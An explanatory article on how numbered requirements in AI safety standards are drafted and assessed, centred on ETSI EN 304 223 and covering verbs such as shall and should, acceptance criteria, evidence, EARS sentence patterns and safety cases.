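# Numbered requirements in AI safety standards: identifiers, normative verbs, severity levels and acceptance criteria

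## What a numbered requirement contains and who uses it

AI safety standards set out what an organisation must do, and sometimes what it should do, when it builds or runs an AI system. Most start from principles, which are short general statements, such as that people should stay responsible for what an AI system does. Principles win wide agreement partly because they don't commit anyone to specific actions. To make a principle checkable, drafters break it into numbered statements called provisions. Some of these are requirements, which anyone who claims to meet the standard must satisfy. An outside assessor can then check the evidence for each requirement and reach a verdict on it.

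*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European standards body ETSI, shows the difference between a principle and a numbered provision. Principle 4 reads "Enable human responsibility for AI systems". Provision 5.1.4-3, under that principle, applies wherever an organisation treats human oversight as one of its controls on a risk. The developer or operator then "shall design, develop, verify and maintain technical measures" that reduce the risk through that oversight.

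An assessor might be assessing a customer-service chatbot that decides which requests are urgent, with staff reviewing its decisions. An assessor who has only Principle 4 can ask whether the company enables human responsibility, but the company will say yes, and the principle gives the assessor nothing more specific to ask. With Provision 5.1.4-3, the assessor can check whether the company's risk assessment lists staff review as a control. If it does, the assessor can ask for the review screen's design, test results and maintenance records. If nobody ever tested the override button, the assessor can record a nonconformity (a finding that the company has not met a requirement) and cite 5.1.4-3, so the company knows what it has to fix or dispute.

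Numbered provisions are more precise than the principle above them, but they can require less than a reader of the principle would expect. Of the five provisions under Principle 4, only 5.1.4-3 is mandatory; the other four are recommendations. Provision 5.1.4-3 applies only where oversight is a risk control, so a developer who never lists oversight as a control can meet all of EN 304 223 with no human oversight in the system.

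### The parts of a requirement

A complete requirement has eight parts. Provision 5.1.4-3 has five of them.

| Part | What it is for | In Provision 5.1.4-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Lets contracts, test reports and findings all point to the same provision | 5.1.4-3 |
| Responsible party | Fixes who has to act and who answers for a failure | "Developers and/or System Operators" |
| Condition | Settles when the provision applies | "Where human oversight is a risk control" |
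| Verb | Separates an obligation from advice or permission | "shall" |
| Action or result | Describes the thing to do or the state to bring about | Design, build, verify and maintain measures that make oversight reduce the risk |
| Severity or tier | Shows how much the requirement counts, or which class of system it covers | None |
| Acceptance criterion | States the condition for a pass | None |
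| Expected evidence | Names the records, observations or test results an assessor will want | None |

A requirement can name who is responsible and still be ambiguous. ETSI defines a developer as whoever creates or adapts a model or system, and a system operator as whoever deploys or maintains it in their own infrastructure. One company can be both. If they are separate companies, the requirement's "and/or" leaves unclear which of them must provide the override button, and each can say the other is responsible.

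It is easy to confuse acceptance criteria with evidence. Suppose the chatbot company stages 200 wrong decisions and submits a log showing that reviewers caught 150 of them. The log is evidence, but an assessor needs an acceptance criterion to decide whether 150 is enough. EN 304 223 has none, for this provision or any other. Read literally, "reduce the risk" is satisfied by any reduction, however small.

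ETSI's companion guide, TR 104 128, offers some help. It gives example measures for each provision of the standard's predecessor, whose wording here is practically the same. For a chatbot that makes triage decisions, the guide suggests showing reviewers a summary of the chatbot's reasoning and letting them change a decision before it goes further. For fraud detection, it suggests ranking flagged transactions by risk and explaining what drove each score. The example for an openly available language model lists robustness checks, confidence thresholds and the logging of flagged outputs, but oddly includes no human reviewer. The guide comes nearest to a test of oversight under a different provision, 5.1.4-1, where it recommends regularly measuring how accurately reviewers judge the system's outputs. It sets no target for that accuracy, and 5.1.4-1 is itself only advice.

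### Binding text and explanatory text

An assessor could not fail the chatbot company for ignoring those examples anyway, because the guide is informative. In standards, normative text sets out what conformity involves, and informative text explains or helps. The two kinds can appear in separate documents or in the same one. In EN 304 223, the provisions are normative, while the notes and reading list are informative. ETSI says the documents on the reading list "are not required for conformance". One of them is TS 104 216, ETSI's specification for assessing systems against these provisions, so a company can claim to meet the standard without having read it.

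Provisions are further divided into requirements and recommendations, which are distinguished by their verbs. A requirement, normally written with "shall", is mandatory for anyone who claims to conform. A recommendation, normally written with "should", is optional, so an assessor would not record a nonconformity if a developer ignored it. Of the 72 provisions in EN 304 223, 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 only recommend, so describing all 72 as requirements overstates the number by almost half.

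Conformity means meeting the requirements of a standard. Compliance is best kept for obeying a law, but usage is loose. ETSI's guide, for example, tells a chatbot builder to ask suppliers for evidence of "compliance" with what was then a voluntary specification. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a set of definitions from the two main global standards bodies, describes conformity assessment as demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements, but states that it does not define "conformity" or deal with compliance. A company can meet every "shall" in a cyber security standard and still break discrimination law, and it can obey the law without adopting any standard. In the European Union, however, companies that follow a standard the authorities have formally cited are presumed to meet the corresponding legal duties.

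It also matters who does the checking. ISO/IEC sort assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing under assessment:

- In a first-party assessment the provider checks its own product. A hired consultant who acts for the provider and under its control is still first-party, and by that definition so is a contractor whom an AI company pays to test its model on the company's terms.
- A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest, typically a purchaser. ISO/IEC also put here regulators who enforce consumer protection law, which may surprise people who think of a regulator as the model of a neutral outsider.
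- A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. ISO's *conformity assessment* page describes certification as the written assurance that an independent body of this sort gives.

"Assessor" on its own means someone independent of the developer, such as a customer's auditor or a certification body. It excludes the developer's own safety team.

### Which parts AI standards leave out

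Six standards, or families of standards, cover most of the variety in how drafters handle these parts.

- EN 304 223 is a security baseline for AI systems at every stage from design to disposal. National standards bodies in Europe had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard of their own.
- GB/T 45654-2025 is the Chinese national standard on basic security for generative AI services, and it has numerical pass rates in its text.
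- OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, now at version 1.0, is a catalogue of 191 testable security requirements from an open community of software security specialists.
- AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that links certification to insurance.
- ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, covers an organisation's management system for AI: its policies, roles and processes.
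- The European standards for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, are the work of a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC and are still being written. Meanwhile AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, has put out non-binding guidance to fill the gap.

Identifiers, verbs and actions are nearly universal. Drafters most often omit acceptance criteria and lists of expected evidence, and many standards also give no severity or tier. The Chinese standard is unusual in setting pass rates; ISO/IEC 42001 sets no performance thresholds. OWASP does better than ETSI on tiers, since it assigns each requirement to one of three levels, from controls that every AI system should have to those for critical infrastructure and other high-value targets. OWASP explains its numbering with requirement C9.4.3: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." The credentials are the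 digital keys by which an AI agent proves its identity to other systems, and rotating them means replacing them. An assessor can check this far more easily than anything under ETSI's Principle 4, by confirming that a schedule exists and that the replacement dates match it. But the requirement sets no maximum interval, so a schedule of one replacement every ten years would pass. It also names no responsible party, because it is addressed to the person doing the verifying. OWASP keeps the audit steps and the list of records to collect in a separate online wiki.

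One reason drafters leave things out of a requirement is to keep different kinds of provision separate. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), a guide for people who write standards, distinguishes requirements on the product or organisation, methods for carrying out a particular check, and rules for running an assessment scheme as a whole. The first of its five principles is to keep these separate. ETSI had already done this for internet-connected consumer devices. As Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* recounts, the standard stated outcomes and left manufacturers free to choose their security measures, and a second specification set out how testers should assess the devices. This is sensible as long as everyone uses the second document. Where it is optional, as TS 104 216 is for EN 304 223, two assessors can check the same requirements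 by different methods.

The other reason is that the right number depends on the use, so a general standard cannot set it. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that a miss rate tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. They want general standards to define the methods and leave the thresholds to separate profiles for sectors such as medicine, rail and banking. They are surely right about thresholds, since no single catch rate for human reviewers would suit both a shopping assistant and a radiology system. But their argument is a much weaker excuse for the missing evidence. A general standard could require every developer who relies on human review to log the reviewers' decisions and the results of tests on them, without setting an error rate for any sector. Bisconti and Galisai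 themselves say that general standards should specify the structure of evidence.

### Drafter, developer and assessor

Three kinds of people work from the text of a requirement, and they want different things from it.

The drafter, usually a member of a technical committee, needs wording that the other members will accept and that will still make sense after the technology changes. Both needs favour general language. The drafter also cannot know who will check compliance, and another principle in the ISO/IEC guide is neutrality towards the parties who carry out assessments. A requirement therefore has to work equally well for a developer checking itself, a customer checking a supplier and a certification body checking an unrelated organisation. A phrase such as "to the satisfaction of the certifier" fails because the first two cases have no certifier.

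Developers should read the requirement before they build the system. They need to know whether it applies to them, what they have to build and which records to keep. If nobody logs the reviewers' overrides during the first year of operation, that information can't be recovered for an audit. Bisconti and Galisai observe that without shared standards, each provider has to invent its own proof that its system is adequate. A requirement that omits the expected evidence leaves part of this problem in place, because developers share a duty but must still guess how to prove they have met it.

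The assessor is the last to use the requirements, working from the finished system and its documents. ISO/IEC note that the requirements have to be fixed before an audit begins, since otherwise the auditor does not know what information to collect. The assessor needs definite criteria to compare that information against, and some assurance that a colleague with the same documents would reach the same verdict. Bisconti and Galisai add that assessors should be able to find their way through the evidence without relying on the provider to interpret it.

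Assessors can still assess a loosely worded requirement. ISO/IEC accept that requirements may be detailed or general, and their definition of inspection allows an inspector to use professional judgement to determine conformity with general ones. An experienced assessor can look at a review screen and form a sound opinion of whether it helps anyone catch a mistake, but the developer may disagree. The phrase "technical measures" in Provision 5.1.4-3 leaves the developer free to choose the measure, which is what developers and most drafters want. If the developer's only measure is a pop-up with an approve button, the assessor has only an opinion with which to oppose it. In its guide, ETSI warns against that design because it trains people to click without reading, but the guide is informative, so the assessor cannot base a nonconformity on it.

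## Splitting a principle into separate requirements

If an assessor can object to a pop-up approve button only as a matter of opinion, the cause is usually how the drafter split the principle into requirements. The safest way to split a principle is to work backwards from a harm and decide on the wording last.

1. **Name the harm.** A principle usually names something good, and several different harms can lie behind it. "Enable human responsibility for AI systems" could guard against a mistake that nobody catches in time, or against a mistake for which nobody answers afterwards. The first calls for a way to review and change decisions, the second for a named person with authority over the system. A drafter who skips this step can easily deal with one harm and forget the other.
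2. **Find the party who can prevent it.** In the case of the customer-service chatbot, only the developer can build a screen on which staff change an urgency rating, and only the operator can put enough staff in front of it. ETSI gets this wrong in Provision 5.2.1-4, which obliges end-users, alongside three other groups, to protect sensitive data. End-users include ordinary consumers, who never claim to conform to a standard, so no assessor will ever check them.
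3. **Fix the point in the life cycle.** The review screen has to exist before launch, but the staffing has to continue for as long as the chatbot runs. If the requirement gives no time, a company can always say that it hasn't got to it yet.
4. **Describe an act or result that an outsider could observe.** "Staff take responsibility for decisions" leaves nothing to look at. A log entry with the time at which a reviewer changed a rating does.

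The drafter then writes one obligation per statement. For the mistake that nobody catches in time, the result might be:

- Before launch, the developer shall provide a control with which a reviewer can change the chatbot's urgency rating.
- While the chatbot is in service, the operator shall have a reviewer on duty.
- When a reviewer changes a rating, the operator shall log the change.

If the company has no reviewer at night, the assessor fails the second statement and passes the other two. If one sentence contained all three, the assessor would have to either fail a working override control because of a staffing problem or invent a partial pass.

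### Tests for a single requirement

Engineers have written requirements for aircraft and software for decades, and drafters of AI safety standards can borrow their tests. The main international standard is ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), which engineers usually cite by its number, 29148. (A third edition is at committee draft, so the 2018 text still applies.) The standard has nine tests for an individual requirement. The *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), has nine with the same names, and the middle column below paraphrases the guide's definitions. Each example on the right fails the test in its row.

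| Test | What the requirement has to do | An AI example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Serve the need or higher requirement above it | Under a principle on human oversight: "The developer shall publish the model's parameter count." |
| Appropriate | Have a level of detail that suits the standard | In a standard for all AI systems: "The override button shall be red." |
| Unambiguous | Mean the same to every reader | "Staff shall review urgent requests promptly." |
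| Complete | Give the conditions and details that the need calls for | "The operator shall keep logs." |
| Singular | State one thing | "The operator shall log overrides and retrain the model." |
| Feasible | Be achievable within limits such as cost, time and law, at acceptable risk | "The chatbot shall never misjudge urgency." |
| Verifiable | Allow someone to show that the system meets it | "Reviewers shall stay attentive." |
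| Correct | Represent accurately the need it came from | Where the need is that reviewers catch mistakes: "The operator shall record when reviewers log in." |
| Conforming | Follow the agreed pattern and style | "Override logs: twelve months." |

An editor can apply six of these tests from the sentence alone. The other three (necessary, feasible and correct) need information about the particular project, according to *ImReq* (2026), a paper on a language-model tool for checking software requirements. A standards committee has no particular project, so it has to ask the people who will use the standard. The UK government did so with the draft code that later became EN 304 223. One provision would have required developers to tell users about additional model functions and let them opt out. Respondents objected that this would be hard with open-source models, whose developers often don't know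 who is using them, and the government changed the provision to cover security updates instead.

Drafters of AI standards have the most trouble with verifiability. *UOOR* (2025), a paper on a method for writing traceable requirements, says 29148 offers little help with it beyond the remark that a measurable requirement is easier to verify. CEN's *European Standards and conformity assessment* sets a policy that drafters write standards so that someone can assess conformity, but the policy leaves them to work out how. The tests also conflict with each other. "Log every override within one second" is less ambiguous than "log overrides", but it may be the wrong level of detail for a standard that covers both chatbots and radiology tools.

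### Sentence patterns

Fixed sentence patterns prevent some faults in requirements. *ReqSeek* (2026) describes the basic pattern in 29148 as a subject, a verb such as "shall", an action and a verifiable constraint. *Digital requirements engineering with an INCOSE-derived SysML meta-model* (2024) reports that uniform structure improves the quality of requirements and that both 29148 and INCOSE recommend it.

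EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, is a well-known set of patterns for writing requirements. Alistair Mavin and colleagues at Rolls-Royce published it in 2009, after working through airworthiness regulations for jet engine control systems. Like AI principles, those regulations mixed broad aims with specific demands. EARS has five basic patterns, and the opening word shows when the requirement applies.

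| Pattern | Opening | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Always applies | None | The operator shall keep a list of every model in service. |
| Applies during a state | While | While no reviewer is on duty, the chatbot shall treat every request as urgent. |
| Applies after an event | When | When a reviewer changes a rating, the system shall log the change. |
| Applies if the product has a feature | Where | Where an AI agent can make payments, the developer shall provide a spending limit. |
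| Deals with something unwanted | If ... then | If the model returns no rating, then the system shall pass the request to a reviewer. |

Drafters can combine the patterns for more complicated cases. They have to adapt the patterns slightly, because EARS normally makes the system the subject of a requirement, whereas most AI standards put obligations on an organisation.

EARS patterns can expose a weak condition. Provision 5.1.4-3 opens with "Where human oversight is a risk control", which is the EARS form for an optional feature, and ETSI does leave oversight optional. But a pattern cannot supply missing content. "When a new threat emerges, the operator shall respond appropriately" is valid EARS, yet an assessor could not check compliance with it.

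### How a British draft became a European standard

EN 304 223 grew out of guidelines on secure AI development that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published with foreign partners in November 2023. In May 2024, the UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* proposed a draft code based on those guidelines, with 73 provisions under 12 principles. After 123 responses and considerable rewriting, the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) appeared in January of that year. ETSI published nearly the same wording in April as a technical specification, TS 104 223. It then took the text through the approval process for a full European standard and published EN 304 223 in December.

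The finished standard has 72 provisions under 13 principles, grouped into five phases. Secure design has 26 provisions, secure development has 31, and the other three phases (deployment, maintenance and end of life) have 15 in total. Most principles include a line naming the parties they mainly apply to.

ETSI's own changes were small, but one was important. The April version listed 21 outside publications as normative references, meaning they were needed to apply the specification. They included a beta version of OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks and a software toolkit from Nvidia. Read literally, the list made a competitor's internal policy part of the specification. In December ETSI moved all 21 to the informative references.

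Most of the splitting happened between the British draft and the British code. The *Government response to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) gives reasons for most of the changes, some of which made the text much easier to check than others did.

- **Public training data.** The draft required developers to validate that public data would not compromise their security. Nobody can do this reliably, because an attacker can hide a few poisoned documents among millions of ordinary ones. The final code requires developers to document how they obtained the data, where it came from and how they use it.
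- **Cryptographic hashes.** In the draft these were one item in a long list of things that a developer should document. Respondents wanted developers to release them, and the government gave them a requirement of their own.
- **Staff training.** The draft had organisations review their security awareness material at least every six months. The government took out all such time periods to avoid being "overly prescriptive", and the provision now has "regularly". An assessor can compare a date with a six-month limit, but has nothing to compare with "regularly".
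- **Recovery after an attack.** The draft required operators to be able to restore a system to a known good state. The code requires a disaster recovery plan that accounts for attacks on AI, and a recovery plan for the AI system that the operator has to test and maintain. It only recommends the ability to restore a known good state. An assessor can therefore fail an operator who never tested the recovery plan, but the code doesn't give the result that the test has to show.
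- **Human responsibility.** The draft of Principle 4 was about making decisions on user interactions with AI-specific risks in mind. It had six provisions, three of them mandatory. Some respondents misread its purpose and others found it too burdensome, so the government gave it a new title and rewrote it around human oversight. One of the three mandatory provisions, on attacks through a developer's programming interface, moved to another principle. The other two became recommendations, and the government added the conditional requirement that is now 5.1.4-3.

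Respondents had also asked for more detail. The UK government added a few sub-provisions but declined to do so as a general policy, and instead put the detail into a separate, optional implementation guide. It declined partly because a "majority" had found the existing detail sufficient, though the figure was only 45%, with 32% saying the detail was insufficient and 23% saying they didn't know. Even among those who were satisfied, the most common comment was a request for more detail.

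### One principle, provision by provision

Principle 8, "Document data, models and prompts", shows what splitting a principle into separate requirements can achieve and where the split was incomplete. It addresses the risk that someone tampers with a model or its training data and nobody can work out what changed. The principle belongs to the development phase, makes developers responsible, and has six provisions.

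| Provision | What developers do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.4-1 | Keep an audit trail of the system's design and of plans for maintaining it after deployment | Required |
| | Make that documentation available to operators and to those who control the data | Recommended |
| 5.2.4-1.1 | Include security information, such as data sources, limitations and likely failures | Recommended |
| 5.2.4-1.2 | Release cryptographic hashes for model components that others receive | Required |
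| 5.2.4-2 | Document how they obtained public training data, its origin and its use | Required |
| 5.2.4-2.1 | Record at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection | Recommended |
| 5.2.4-3 | Keep a log of changes to system prompts and other settings | Recommended |

Provision 5.2.4-2 follows the four steps closely. It even includes the harm, which is that public data may be poisoned and developers will probably find out only after training, if at all. Its weakness is that the web address and date are only recommended, although ETSI explains that they let developers identify whether a reported poisoning attack reached their data. A developer who writes "public web pages, collected by our crawler, used for pretraining" has arguably met the requirement but still can't tell whether a poisoned page got in.

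The last row has a different problem, because it conflicts with a provision under another principle. An unrecorded change to a system prompt, the standing instructions that shape how a chatbot behaves, could make an incident very hard to investigate. Provision 5.2.4-3 only recommends a log of such changes, but 5.1.2-3 requires an audit trail that covers the "lifecycle management" of prompts, so a developer who keeps no record of them has probably failed a requirement. INCOSE's rule that each requirement should be expressed "once and only once" addresses this problem.

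Provision 5.2.4-1.2, on hashes, is the best drafted of the six. A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. The assessor picks a model file that the developer has released, calculates its hash and compares the result with the published one. The provision has one party, one act and a clear condition, so two assessors would almost certainly agree on whether the developer has met it.

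Even so, the requirement does not fully achieve its stated purpose of letting others verify that a component is authentic. If the developer publishes the hash on the same server as the model, an attacker who breaks in can replace both. A digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, would protect against this as long as the key was stored elsewhere. The draft included "hashes or signatures", but the rewritten requirement omits signatures.

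### Faults in the wording, and two repairs

The first sentence of Provision 5.1.3-1 contains two obligations, to analyse threats and to manage security risks. The second adds recommendations about reviewing the analysis and covering particular attacks. A company could have an excellent threat analysis and do nothing about the results, and the assessor would have to record both facts under one identifier. Provision 5.1.2-7 combines a requirement and a recommendation in a single sentence. An organisation that works with an external provider "shall undertake a due diligence assessment" and "should ensure" that the provider follows the standard. Someone who reads in an audit report that a company met 5.1.2-7 can't tell whether its provider follows the standard.

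Vague wording is a bigger problem, because it remains after the sentence is split. Developers must put "proportionate protections" around training data and model weights that could be confidential (5.2.1-4.2), and provide security updates "where possible" (5.4.1-1). *Rapid quality assurance with Requirements Smells* (2016) draws on 29148 for a list of warning signs in wording, including loopholes and subjective language. INCOSE lists "where possible" among the escape clauses to avoid. It doesn't mention "proportionate", but it warns against similar words such as "adequate", "appropriate" and "reasonable".

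Drafters have a fair reason for using such words. A hobbyist's image classifier and a frontier model do not need the same security, and a developer sometimes cannot patch an old model. ETSI partly addresses the second case by also requiring contingency plans for when updates are not available. A standard could better allow for these differences by requiring the developer to record which protections it has chosen and which risks they address, and then to keep to that record. The developer would still set its own level of protection, but the assessor could at least check that it had kept to that level and question a level that was obviously too low.

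The most ambitious requirement is 5.1.2-2, under which developers and operators must ensure that AI systems "are designed and implemented to withstand" adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. If this means that a system has to withstand every attack, no current system conforms. ETSI comes close to acknowledging this in 5.1.3-4, where it notes that AI systems will still have a higher level of risk whatever controls people apply. Nearly everyone conforms if the developer only has to design the system with attacks in mind. The requirement also combines three hazards, two activities and two parties, so one identifier covers twelve combinations.

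Provision 5.1.2-7 is easy to repair. It becomes one requirement and one recommendation, each with its own number and a point in time:

- Before an organisation signs a contract with an external AI provider, it shall complete a written assessment of the provider's security.
- Before an organisation signs a contract with an external AI provider, it should obtain evidence that the provider conforms to EN 304 223.

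Provision 5.1.2-2 needs more work, because the drafter has to replace an impossible result with acts that make it more likely:

- Before each release, the developer shall test the system against every type of attack in its threat analysis.
- Before each release, the developer shall test the system with inputs outside its intended use.
- If the system fails one of these tests, then the developer shall record either a fix or its reason for accepting the remaining risk.
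- If the model stops working in service, then the operator shall switch to a fallback that the developer has documented.

An assessor could check all four requirements, but they allow a developer to release a system that fails every test, provided the developer writes down why. The original wording appeared to forbid that. Adding a pass mark would prevent it, but the drafter would have to find a number that suited every system in scope.

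### Requiring an action, a result or a safety case

The corrected 5.1.2-2 requires a set of actions instead of a result. Drafters face this choice with every harm, but they can also ask the developer for a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Required actions are the easiest to check, because the developer knows in advance what to do and the assessor looks for evidence that it was done. They work well when everyone agrees that the action helps, as with hashes, but badly when the field has no settled method. The UK draft had detailed provisions on evaluating models, including a recommendation for red teaming, in which friendly testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Some respondents found this too prescriptive because there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. The UK government cut the provisions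 back, and the main requirement on operators is now to conduct testing before deployment, which a single afternoon of testing would satisfy.

A required result leaves the developer free to choose the means and bases the verdict on what the system does. Some results can be checked without a number. For example, an assessor can check that "the operator can restore the system to a known good state" by asking for a demonstration. But many important results in AI safety need a measurement, which can stop reflecting the harm. If the standard requires reviewers to catch a certain share of wrong decisions in a staged test, the company can stage easy mistakes or warn the reviewers that a test is coming.

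The standard that relies most openly on safety cases is UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020 for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products. It doesn't set a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate. The developer has to argue that its product is acceptably safe, break that claim into smaller claims and support each with evidence, and an independent assessor examines the whole. To stop developers from leaving out awkward subjects, UL 4600 has long lists of topics for the argument to address, in four grades:

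- *Mandatory* topics belong in every safety case.
- The developer may leave out a *required* topic only if it cannot apply to the product, and has to explain why. A topic about passengers, for instance, cannot apply to a vehicle that carries only parcels.
- A *highly recommended* topic is good practice, and a developer who omits it has to give a reason.
- *Recommended* topics are optional, and the developer owes no explanation.

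The two middle grades improve on a plain "should". Under EN 304 223, a developer can ignore a recommendation without explanation, so the assessor never learns whether the developer had a good reason or forgot.

A safety case for the chatbot might start with the claim that a wrong urgency rating will not leave a customer in danger. The company would then argue that reviewers see each rating in time, can recognise a wrong one and have the authority to change it. An assessor would soon ask who reviews the ratings at three in the morning. None of ETSI's provisions on human oversight would lead an assessor to that question as directly.

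Safety cases suit new technology because nobody has to know the right measures in advance. They are also expensive, and fluent writing can hide a weak argument. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. They missed the danger that probably caused the fire. An AI company under pressure to launch has at least as much reason to assume that its system is safe.

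A standard can require actions in some places and arguments in others. Demanding a full safety case from every small business with a chatbot would be unreasonable, and a baseline like EN 304 223 rightly consists mostly of required actions. But human oversight is one of the areas where required actions work worst, because so much depends on how people behave once the review screen is in place. A two-page argument for why reviewers will catch serious mistakes would give an assessor more to examine than ETSI's "technical measures".

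### Meeting every requirement and still breaching the principle

A company may be able to meet every requirement drawn from a principle and still defeat the principle's purpose, however carefully drafters split it. Suppose the chatbot company follows all five provisions under Principle 4, including the four optional ones. It builds a clear review screen, explains each rating, tests the override control, checks the data controls and tells users what they mustn't do with the chatbot. But it gives each reviewer 400 decisions an hour, the reviewers approve everything, and no manager answers for the results. The company still conforms, even though no human is responsible in any sense the principle's supporters would recognise.

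The nine tests don't catch this, because they apply to one requirement at a time. ISO/IEC/IEEE distinguish whether requirements are well formed from whether they define the right system. INCOSE adds tests for whole sets of requirements. One is whether somebody can confirm that meeting the set will achieve the higher-level requirement.

A drafter can do this with a coverage argument, by listing the ways the principle could fail, linking each to the requirements that address it, and explaining why those requirements are enough. Engineers record the links in a table called a traceability matrix. EN 304 223 doesn't include one, but a rough version for Principle 4 is quick to make.

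| How human responsibility could fail | Provision |
|---|---|
| Reviewers have no means of stepping in | 5.1.4-1 (recommended); 5.1.4-3 (required if oversight is a risk control) |
| Reviewers cannot judge the output | 5.1.4-2 (recommended) |
| The developer leaves out security controls that the data's custodian specified | 5.1.4-4 (recommended) |
| Users put the system to a prohibited use | 5.1.4-5 (recommended) |
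| Reviewers have too little time, or approve everything | None, since staffing is not a "technical measure" |
| No named person answers for the system's decisions | None |

The table shows two gaps that are hard to see in the provisions. But it covers only the failures its author thought of, so it helps to have outsiders add rows. The British consultation did this to some extent. Half of the 100 respondents to the question thought something was missing from the draft. Several pointed out that it didn't cover the end of a system's life, and the UK government added Principle 13, on disposing of data and models. The government rejected proposals on ethics, bias and safety because the code was about security. That was a reasonable limit, but "human responsibility" is much broader than security, so readers of the title may expect more than a security standard covers.

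The other defence is a catch-all requirement, which covers cases that the specific requirements miss. Provision 5.1.3-1, for example, requires developers to "manage security risks", so a developer who learns of a new kind of attack has to manage that risk even if no provision mentions the attack. But a catch-all tends to be as vague as the principle it protects. If the assessor says that the company has managed a risk badly and the company disagrees, they again have only their opinions to rely on.

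A narrower version would work better: "For each harm in its risk assessment that no other requirement covers, the organisation shall record the measure it has taken and why it considers that measure sufficient." The assessor can check whether the records exist and whether the reasons are sound. A company could still leave a harm out of its risk assessment, so the standard would also need to list what the assessment must consider, and no such list is ever complete. The objection therefore still holds in theory, but in practice the gaps would be fewer and harder to exploit. If the list included reviewer workload, an assessor who watched someone approve 400 decisions in an hour could cite that provision.

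## Choosing between shall, should and may

An assessor could cite that provision only because it uses "shall". If the drafter had written "should", the company could leave its reviewers on 400 decisions an hour and still claim to conform. Drafters can easily choose the wrong verb because the main rulebooks differ on several of them.

### What the rulebooks say

ISO/IEC (2021) define the verbs for international standards in Part 2 of their Directives, which sets the drafting rules for all their committees. The 2021 edition is still in force. ISO (2026) announced a new Part 1, on committee procedure, that takes effect on 5 October 2026, but it does not replace Part 2.

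Under these rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, which identifies one course as particularly suitable without ruling out others. "May" gives permission, and "can" describes what is possible. Drafters use "must" only for constraints that come from outside the standard, such as a national law or a fact of nature. One example in the Directives is that fish must keep a balance of salt and water in their bodies. Drafters may express provisions only with verbs on the Directives' list, which does not include "will".

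ETSI's rules are close to these. ETSI (2026) uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and EN 304 223 includes ETSI's standard notice that "must" is allowed only in direct quotations. The engineering association IEEE similarly allows "must" only for unavoidable situations and "will" only for statements of fact, according to its *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can*.

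Unlike ISO, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, uses MUST as its first word for an absolute requirement. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), known as RFC 2119, lists SHALL and REQUIRED as synonyms. Its SHOULD is also stronger than ISO's, since anyone who departs from it needs a valid reason and has to understand and weigh the consequences first. *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017), published as RFC 8174, settled a long-running confusion by limiting these meanings to words in capitals.

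| Word | ISO/IEC | ETSI | IEEE | Bradner, in capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shall | Requirement | Requirement | Requirement | Requirement |
| must | Outside constraints only | Only in quotations | Unavoidable situations only | Requirement |
| should | Recommendation | Recommendation | Recommendation | Follow, unless there is a well-considered reason not to |
| may | Permission | Permission | Permission | Optional |
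| can | Possibility or ability | Possibility or ability | Possibility or ability | Not defined |
| will | Not a permitted form | Not for requirements | Statements of fact only | Not defined |

Readers will interpret "The operator must log every override" differently depending on the conventions they follow. An ISO reader should understand that a law already requires the log. An IETF reader will treat the lower-case "must" as ordinary English and look elsewhere for the requirement. Most other people will read the sentence as an order.

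This matters for AI standards because many of the people who write them learned their habits from internet protocols. If an engineer pastes a company's internal rules into an ETSI draft and an editor changes each "must" to "shall", background sentences become requirements. OASIS, a consortium that publishes software standards, lets its committees use either the IETF or the ISO set of words, but not both in one document. *Keyword Guidelines for OASIS Specifications and Standards* (Durusau and Knight, 2021) warns that even capitalizing a lower-case "must" changes what implementers have to do and may require a new public review.

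The verb can also show what kind of document the reader has. ETSI's technical reports and guides are entirely informative, so ETSI tells writers to avoid "shall", "must" and even "has to" in them. IEEE SA, IEEE's standards arm, associates "shall" with standards, "should" with recommended practices and "may" with guides.

### "May not", and other problems of translation

For a few years, ISO's rules used "may not" to mean that something was optional. Drafters had long written "need not" for this, but the 2018 edition of the ISO/IEC Directives replaced it with "may not". Under the new rule, "The operator may not log overrides" meant that logging was optional, though nearly anyone unfamiliar with the rule would have read it as a ban.

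ISO/IEC dropped "may not" in 2021 and did not bring "need not" back. The current Directives call negative permissions ambiguous and advise drafters to state what is allowed, or to write a requirement or recommendation against doing something. Drafters must also use "shall not", rather than "may not", for prohibitions. The older meaning survives in some places, such as Durusau and Knight's guidelines, which came out a month before the 2021 Directives and still list "may not" as "not required". ETSI kept "need not" throughout, which was the better choice because it is hard to misread.

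Translation creates more chances to choose the wrong verb. KANBrief (2015), the newsletter of a German commission on workplace safety and standards, notes that translators must follow fixed tables of verbs, as drafters do. The internal regulations of CEN and CENELEC give the German forms, and GB/T 1.1, China's national rules for drafting standards, gives the Chinese ones.

| English | German | Chinese |
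|---|---|---|
| shall | muss | 应 (yīng) |
| shall not | darf nicht | 不应 (bù yīng) |
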